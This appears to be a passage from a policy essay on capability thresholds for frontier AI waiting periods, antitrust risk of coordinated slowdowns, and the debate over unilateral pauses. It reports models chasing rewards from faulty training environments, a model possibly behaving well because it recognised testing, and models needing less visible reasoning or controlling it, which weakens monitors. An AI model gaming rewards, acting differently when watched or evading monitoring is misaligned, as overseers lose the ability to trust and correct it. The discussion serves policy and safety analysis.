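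A law that requires a waiting period for models with "significantly greater capabilities" needs a way to recognise them. If regulators judged models by loss alone, o1 would not have triggered a wait, though it was a much better reasoner than its predecessor.

The worry about manipulation is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A company could make its loss look worse by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. The company would lose little by doing this, because these changes need not harm the finished model and customers do not pay for pretraining loss. A company that wanted a worse score on a general capability index would have to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport the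 results, which an auditor has a better chance of catching.

Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining alone could make models more dangerous. Companies would probably take smaller base models and train them harder with reinforcement learning, and might move ordinary text prediction into that stage to avoid the limit. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

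He supports the argument with an automated alignment audit of four models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time. The misbehaviour score was 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well partly because it detected that it was being tested. Four models are also too few to show that better pretraining caused the improvement.

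OpenAI also has a good argument. Companies monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning, which would leave monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes the problem and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. But he argues that stronger pretraining also produces better monitors, and he considers it riskier to cap pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. His argument depends on monitors improving as fast as the models they watch, and whether they will is an open question.

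Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and also track general capability after all training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how large a part people still play in that research. Embedded evaluators, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, would test the strongest internal models. His framework also includes a waiting period of some days before a new frontier model may do capabilities research, to leave time for these assessments. This gives the wait a clearer purpose than the announcement did, but his list is harder to turn into a rule than a single number, because someone has to decide what to do when the measures conflict.

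Neither company wants to rely on the computation used in training, although California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use it to define a frontier model, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to McCandlish, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic wants lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. A legally required waiting period that used the existing definition could miss models that Amodei wants it to cover.

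### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to solve the incentive problem by agreeing to slow down together risk antitrust lawsuits. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

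Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides by itself to delay a product has made no such agreement. Similar behaviour by several companies is not enough to prove an agreement either. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts beyond similar behaviour that suggested the companies had agreed.

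Anthropic's 14-day wait is fairly safe legally on this view, because the company adopted it alone and did not make it conditional on what rivals do. If OpenAI copied it for its own reasons, that would probably be lawful too. The risk would rise if the two companies negotiated the number of days, or if each promised to wait only as long as the other did. The risk from Pachocki's common limits is somewhere in between. Kaplan says each company could adopt them individually, but the companies would have to settle on the same test and thresholds, which is hard to do without talking to each other.

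An antitrust waiver would reduce the legal risk of such talks, but it could also protect an agreement made more for profit than for safety. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A statutory waiting period would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be following the law and wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

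### Whether to act without the others

Some critics think Anthropic should not wait for rivals or Congress to act. Häggström objects that Amodei is unwilling to adopt the 60-to-90-day wait alone. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), the position that OpenAI, Anthropic and their employees should stop the dangerous work and say publicly why.

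The blogger Scott Alexander opposes that course in *Against SURA*, an essay on LessWrong. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have written critical replies. Buterin wrote his two days before Amodei announced the wait.

If Anthropic stopped today and no other company changed course, any given level of AI would arrive later by roughly Anthropic's lead at most, which is a few months on Amodei's figures. That delay is much longer than a 14-day wait would produce, but far shorter than the years that some safety researchers want. Most of the benefit of stopping would therefore have to come from raising awareness. A leading company that gave up its business because it considered the work too dangerous might persuade governments to act or its rivals' employees to leave.

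If Anthropic stopped and no other company followed, a less careful company could take the lead, and Anthropic would have fewer frontier models to study and less influence over the rules. Anthropic used this argument in February to justify dropping its unilateral commitment to pause. Under Häggström's principle, a company should take any chance of delaying a catastrophe, but the principle does not establish that stopping would delay one. However, Anthropic's presence also pushes its rivals to move faster, so its departure might let them slow down a little. Nobody can test these predictions unless a company stops.

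Amodei thinks Anthropic does more good by staying near the front and showing that careful practices are possible. He describes how this "Race to the Top" works in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers and in the press.

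Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects it can mislead rivals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice because they think the company wants to hear it, and rivals may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He also thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the short term. According to Constantin's *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (2026), Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October by pointing out that the company had held back Mythos for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control.

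Recent events give the theory some support. OpenAI has matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic published its loss curve twelve days after OpenAI did. Good practice evidently spreads in both directions. But a waiting period directly slows research, which publishing a curve or admitting an evaluator does not, so rivals have a stronger reason not to copy it.

Amodei accepts that the leading company also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz points to this concession, and it weakens the case for keeping the voluntary wait so short. If Anthropic could still influence the industry from a close second place, losing a few weeks of its lead to a 60-day wait would not ruin the strategy. But it would have to stay close, because if it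 fell far behind it would lose the customers and revenue that pay for its chips.

Anthropic also needs to repair its reputation among the people its recruiting depends on. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, Nolan reports, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The 14-day wait may help win back some of those researchers, who could study each new model before it is used to develop the next one. Capabilities researchers may like the wait less, because a rival can offer them its newest model on the first day.
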